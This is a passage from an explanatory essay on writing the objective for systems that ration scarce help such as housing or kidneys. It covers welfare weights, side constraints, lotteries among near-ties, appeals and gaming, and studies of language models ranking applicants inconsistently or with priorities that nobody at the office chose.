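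Secrecy also hurts the people who are waiting. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that people would be less likely to engage with the government if they knew help would take ten years. That may be true, but someone who knows she has almost no chance of a flat can decide to move in with a sister in another city or take a room she would otherwise have turned down, and staff who keep her hopeful are making that decision for her.

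Scoring is itself a burden. It is a lot to ask 100 people about drugs, beatings and breakdowns when 97 of them will get nothing for answering. The Los Angeles team recommends that staff not use the new tool at a first meeting. An office could go further by starting with a few plain questions about eligibility and leaving the painful ones until it has a home the person might get.

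## Writing the objective of a system that rations help

A housing office that wants software to rank its waiting list has to tell the programmers what would make one list better than another. Programmers call this statement the objective. When help has a fixed number of places, the office can write it as a formula:

maximise Σ wᵢ × bᵢ × zᵢ, subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ k and the side constraints

Here i stands for one applicant, and Σ means adding up over all applicants. The variable zᵢ is 1 if applicant i gets a place and 0 if not, and k is the capacity. The applicant's expected benefit is bᵢ, and the welfare weight wᵢ is how much a gain to that applicant counts relative to the same gain to someone else. Side constraints are rules the list must follow even when breaking them would do more good.

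Without side constraints, the office finds the best list by multiplying each applicant's weight by their expected benefit, sorting the results from highest to lowest, and filling the places in that order. With equal weights, this ranks applicants by expected benefit.

The formula suits rationing help because the person the office selects is the one who gains. If a court used it to decide whom to detain, the formula would allow jailing an innocent person whenever that made enough other people safer.

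### Whether to score individuals at all

An office can also offer help to a whole school or neighbourhood, which requires far less data about individuals. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System instead scores each student, so that schools can help those who seem unlikely to graduate. According to Liu and colleagues, an observational study by Juan Perdomo and others suggested that the system had little or no effect on how students did. Mashiat, Fowler and Das note in *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) that Perdomo's team also found that modelling each student's risk did no better than targeting on a broader scale.

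A risk score can do no more good than the help people receive because of it. Liu and colleagues contrast Wisconsin with Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) used a mathematical model to compare scoring individuals with targeting whole units, such as neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which extends the model to cases where privacy limits the data, summarises their finding that scoring individuals works better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

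Scoring individual households helps less when inequality between neighbourhoods is high. Suppose a team can visit 100 homes across two neighbourhoods of 100 homes each, and 40 of the 200 households are close to eviction. If 36 of them live in one neighbourhood, visiting every home there reaches 36, and a perfect score would add only four. If 20 live in each, visiting every home in one neighbourhood reaches 20, and a perfect score would reach all 40.

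Mashiat and colleagues question two assumptions in the model. It counts the cost of finding people under individual targeting, but only the cost of helping them under neighbourhood targeting. It also assumes that officials who target a neighbourhood already know who is best off there and skip them. Real canvassers knock on every door, and much of the cost of canvassing is travel.

They therefore built a model in which visiting another neighbourhood takes more resources than visiting next door, and fitted it to eviction court records from St Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Individual targeting still reached considerably more high-risk households than going neighbourhood by neighbourhood. The comparison counts households visited, so it doesn't show how many evictions the visits would prevent.

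An office that scores people also has to decide when to score them. Watching applicants for longer improves the predictions, but some of them may lose their homes in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) found, in a simulation with 10,000 people, that waiting can do less good than acting on rougher early scores when inequality or the budget is high.

Money spent on prediction could instead pay for more places. Perdomo has compared these two uses in theoretical work, and an office can compare them with its own figures, as in the Hello Baby example.

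### What the score should predict

The best-known example of predicting the wrong thing comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that a large hospital used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated high cost as a sign of high need.

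Among patients at the score that qualified them automatically, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software did not use race, but the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had worse access to care. The model therefore correctly predicted lower costs for them. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in illness would have raised the share of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

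These figures describe software from the 2010s. The researchers then worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the gap in illness by 84%. A 2024 US rule under the Affordable Care Act required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from the tools that support their decisions. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies that also found racial bias in the medical answers of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

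The arguments for predicting cost are that insurers record it for nearly everyone and that it puts a broken leg and a stroke on the same scale. But what an institution spent on someone depends partly on how well it treated them, so a score based on spending will lead a hospital to keep neglecting patients it has neglected before.

An office can check its choice of outcome before using a score by training one model for each plausible outcome and comparing who would get a place under each. Obermeyer and colleagues did this, and the black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14% when the model predicted cost to 27% when it predicted chronic illnesses. Staff could then read the files of people who would get a place under one outcome but not another.

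Even with the right outcome, the office still needs evidence of what the help changes before it can fill in b.

### Who sets the weights

Programmers can write any weight into the software, but they have no mandate to decide whose gains count for more. Elected officials do, though they may not want to be publicly responsible for the choice. Some people propose asking the public, as OPTN's committee did for lungs. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how lay people think about kidney allocation, points out that such proposals assume people have stable, well-defined moral preferences.

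People's views on who should get scarce help may depend on the information they are shown. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Amanda Kube and others asked 458 people online which of two homeless households should get the more intensive help. Some favoured households at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured those at lower risk. Seeing a model's predictions nudged undecided people towards the lower-risk households. A board that surveys the public could ask the same questions with and without predictions to see how much the predictions change the answers.

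Sharma and Wilder used a formula that reduces the argument to one number. Rank everyone by baseline risk and let r run from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. Let R be how much more a gain counts at the 75th percentile of risk than at the 25th. Each person's weight is then proportional to

R^(2r)

If R is 1, everyone's gains count equally. If R is 2, the person at the very top counts four times as much as the person at the very bottom, and if R is 4.5, about twenty times as much.

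Suppose an office has two flats and four applicants. The last three columns multiply each person's expected benefit by their weight.

| | Risk percentile | Expected benefit | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun | 95th | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Kay | 75th | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1.43 |
| Leo | 50th | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mia | 25th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

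With equal weights, Leo and Mia get the flats, and over 100 such groups the flats would prevent 44 cases of homelessness. If R is 2, Kay and Leo get them, and the flats would prevent 35 cases. If R is 4.5, Kay and Jun get them, and the flats would prevent 21. The board can then see how many fewer cases the flats would prevent as it gives more priority to people at high risk.

The office can also find the values of R at which the list changes. Kay replaces Mia when R reaches 1.6, and Jun replaces Leo at about 3.8. Two board members who favour 2 and 3 therefore don't need to agree on a value, because both give the same list. If the list changed at 2.1, they would need to agree, and the office could tell them whose flat depended on the choice.

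### Rules that no weight can override

A large enough benefit can outweigh any consideration that is given a weight in the objective. Some considerations should not be outweighed, so they belong among the side constraints. An office might decide, for example, that it will never evict a tenant because a needier person has applied, never penalise anyone for refusing help, and never rank people by their social worth, as the Seattle dialysis committees did.

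Absolute rules are easier to keep when they forbid something than when they guarantee something. An office can always avoid ranking people by social worth. But if it promises that people fleeing violence will come first, and 130 of them apply for 100 flats, it cannot keep the promise to all of them. It still has to rank the 130, and nobody else gets a flat. Reserving a share of the flats for people fleeing violence, as the UK does with livers for patients with variant syndromes, limits how many flats other applicants can lose.

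Rules of this kind can also conflict with public opinion. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) draws on an earlier study in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking but had since stopped. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. An office that took its weights from such a survey would rank people lower for habits they had already given up.

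Some will say that blame should count, since a person who took care of their health has done more to deserve the kidney. Others will object that addiction and poverty leave some people with much less choice than others, and that patients will hide their habits from their doctors if admitting them means losing an organ. An office that accepts these objections can forbid weights based on blame but still let a model use smoking to predict benefit, for example because smokers recover less well from hip surgery. Smokers then lose priority only to the extent that they would gain less from the operation.

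### Drawing lots among near-ties

Expected benefits are estimates, and many applicants will have estimates too close to separate. Suppose an office has 100 flats and 400 applicants. It gives 70 flats to the 70 applicants with the highest estimates. The next 90 are nearly tied, so it draws lots among them for the other 30 flats. Each of the 90 has a one in three chance, and the remaining 240 get nothing.

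The draw gives up little expected benefit if the ties are real. If expected benefit falls evenly from 0.22 to 0.18 across the 90, giving the flats to the first 30 would prevent about 6.4 cases of homelessness, and drawing lots would prevent about 6.0. Besides the moral case for lotteries, a draw lets the office estimate the effect of a flat by comparing the 30 winners with the 60 losers, because only chance separates them. The office can do this research without leaving any flat empty.

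Suppose that a year later 6 of the winners (20%) and 24 of the losers (40%) have become homeless. The flats seem to have cut the risk by 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so one draw is barely enough to show that they helped at all. If the office held a similar draw every month for a year and saw the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 5 or 6 points. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff, so the office could use it to estimate what an extra flat would achieve but would learn little about the top 70.

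Randomising over more of the list would provide more information about the effects of help. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, worked with Allegheny County's human services department on rules that give people with greater need a better chance of help. Their rules could often reach high-need people 90% as well as the best possible targeting, while needing at most about twice as many participants as an ordinary randomised trial to estimate the average effect. However, some people in great need would have only a good chance of help, when a strict ranking would have guaranteed it.

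A one-off lottery does not fit an office where flats and applicants arrive all year. Such offices often sort applicants into priority queues and serve each queue in order of arrival. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose assigning applicants to queues by lottery and leaving the rest of the process unchanged.

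Suppose there are three queues of equal size and enough flats for half of all applicants. Everyone in the top queue gets a flat, half of the middle queue does, and nobody in the bottom queue does. The office could give higher-risk applicants a 1/2 chance of the top queue, 1/3 of the middle and 1/6 of the bottom, and reverse the odds for lower-risk applicants. A higher-risk applicant would then have a 2/3 chance of a flat, and a lower-risk applicant a 1/3 chance.

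Comparing people who got flats with people who did not could still mislead. If a recession brings in more applicants and makes life harder for them, a smaller share will get flats and a larger share will become homeless, so the flats will look more effective than they are. Lee and colleagues avoid this by comparing people according to the queue they drew, which the recession cannot affect. The result applies only to people for whom the queue decided whether they got a flat.

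Researchers tested the method on records of 2,317 people from a large county's housing programme, but they simulated the outcomes and assumed that a flat helped everyone equally. No office has yet shown that the method works in practice. It also treats a flat after a week and a flat after a year as the same help, which someone who spent that year in a shelter would find hard to accept. An office can add a limit on how much the chances of different groups may differ.

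### Reuse, appeals and gaming

An objective covers only the decision the office wrote it for. If the police could search a list of people who need housing help, a high score could draw police attention, as Chicago's list did. The people with the highest scores would then benefit less from a place, and some would hide their problems or stop applying. An office can prevent this by deleting scores once it has filled the places and by keeping them out of any database that police, landlords or immigration officials can reach.

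A score might also save someone, for instance by alerting child protection to a family in danger. But staff can still report danger they see, and the family applied for help without agreeing to an investigation.

Appeals are harder when capacity is fixed, because an applicant who wins one may take a place from someone who did nothing wrong. The office can plan for this by holding back 3 of its 100 flats if it expects to turn down 300 people, 30 of whom will appeal and 3 of whom will succeed. An appeal can correct a wrong date or add something the file leaves out. People should be able to challenge the weights too, but in public, and any change should apply to everyone at once, since changing the weights for one applicant would be unfair to the rest.

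People who write well or have a good caseworker are probably more likely to appeal, so staff could also check a random sample of the cases the office turned down. This would find errors affecting people who would never have appealed.

The office should also watch for gaming, as in Los Angeles, where some caseworkers gave all their clients the maximum score. One sign is a cluster of applicants just above the threshold. If the cluster moves up when the office raises the threshold, people are probably choosing answers to reach it. The office can check the answers by having a different worker interview a random sample of applicants again.

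Someone should also check that the score works where the office uses it. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an outside test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

Staff may also ignore a good score. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which a tool recommended employment programmes for jobseekers based on how much each was estimated to benefit, and caseworkers mostly disregarded the recommendations.

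### Asking a language model instead

Instead of using a formula, an office could paste two case files into a language model and ask which applicant should get the flat. Pokharel and colleagues call this "vibe prioritization". They tested it on assessments of 1,584 homeless single adults, families and young people in St Louis. To keep the files private, they used two small open models that ran on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking.

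When each model ranked the same files twice, the agreement between its two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models seemed to rely on different answers in each run, and in several rankings a question the person had not answered was among the strongest influences. The rankings also had almost no relation to official VI-SPDAT vulnerability scores, but that is not much of a fault because the VI-SPDAT is a poor guide to who is vulnerable.

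A follow-up study offers a cheap test that an office can run before it trusts any such ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count cycles, in which a model prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Carl and Carl to Ana. The share of possible cycles that a model avoids is its coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

T is the number of cycles, and T_max is the most there could be. With 30 applicants, there are 435 pairs to compare and T_max is 1,120. Someone who decided every pair by tossing a coin would produce about 1,015 cycles on average, giving a ζ of about 0.09.

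The office has to check both ζ and whether repeated runs give the same ranking. If ζ is low, more comparisons will not help, because the judgements contradict each other. If ζ is high but two runs give different rankings, the office probably needs more comparisons. Of three small models, Qwen gave the most stable rankings from run to run in all four datasets but had the lowest ζ in three of them. Neither check can detect a model that is consistently biased.

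The models in both studies were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and better ones may contradict themselves less. But even a consistent model has priorities that nobody at the office chose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on pairs of imaginary kidney patients. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, no matter how much that patient drank or how ill they were. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Most people gave weight to both age and drinking. In the formula's terms, these models put unlimited weight on one fact about a person.

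Hosseini and colleagues later tested 19 configurations of newer models with the patients who had given up harmful habits. Models that reasoned before answering gave the kidney to the patient without such a history only 9% of the time, compared with 68% for people. They mostly chose to allocate it at random, although they agreed with people that patients were responsible for their habits. Models in the earlier study rarely chose a coin toss even when they could. Hosseini and colleagues think the results differ because their two patients were identical except for a habit that the models did not count.

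Refusing to ration by blame is a respectable position, and some offices would want that rule. But a doctor who used such a model would not know the rule was there. She would read in its output that a patient was responsible for his illness and might expect its recommendation to reflect this.

Small changes in wording can also shift a model's priorities. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases and found that the models strongly favoured sharing resources equally over giving priority to the neediest. The models tended to favour fairness between patients when a committee was making the decision, the patient's welfare when a doctor was deciding, and the patient's wishes when the patient was deciding.

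Gibson and colleagues described two patients to GPT-5.2 and three other models, then added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds, such as their income. In 16 of 32 combinations of model and background, the sentence's effect depended on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. An applicant's chances could depend on how a programmer set up the conversation.

Training a model on people's choices helps somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions about kidneys, which raised the best model's accuracy in predicting further decisions from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% with the same data, and an applicant could read it.

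A safer use for a language model would be finding facts in long case notes, such as the date someone lost their home, while the published formula does the ranking. Staff would still have to check those facts, but they can check a date against a document.

### Should moral weights be numbers?

Some people would object to writing weights down. Six years in shelters and a child's asthma may both be reasons to give someone a flat, even if nothing determines how many years in shelters would count as much as the asthma. A number can also look more exact than the thinking behind it, and a caseworker who meets an applicant may notice something that no formula includes.

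The usual reply is that every ranking implies some weights. If a caseworker gives a flat to Jun, whose expected benefit is 0.06, instead of Leo, whose expected benefit is 0.20, she treats a gain to Jun as worth more than three times as much as the same gain to Leo. Rules without numbers also imply weights. Liu and colleagues cite research on US housing vouchers which found that the priority categories mixed several values, including health needs, ties to the area and old ideas about which poor people deserve help. The categories implied trade-offs among these values that nobody had written down.

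The reply is right about any office that ranks hundreds of people by a fixed rule. But one choice by the caseworker only limits what the weights can be, without committing her to any particular number. She may also have chosen Jun because the office had promised him a flat, which has nothing to do with how much his gain counts. If her choices form a cycle, no set of weights fits them. A cycle is a poor defence of deciding without numbers, though, because whichever applicant she chose, she would have preferred another.

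The objection is a good reason not to treat any single weight as exactly correct. A board can adopt a range and ask staff to report whose place changes within it. For Jun, Kay, Leo and Mia, any R between 1.6 and 3.8 gives the flats to Kay and Leo. If the board's range runs from 2 to 5, Kay gets a flat at every value, and the board members have to choose between Leo and Jun and give their reasons.
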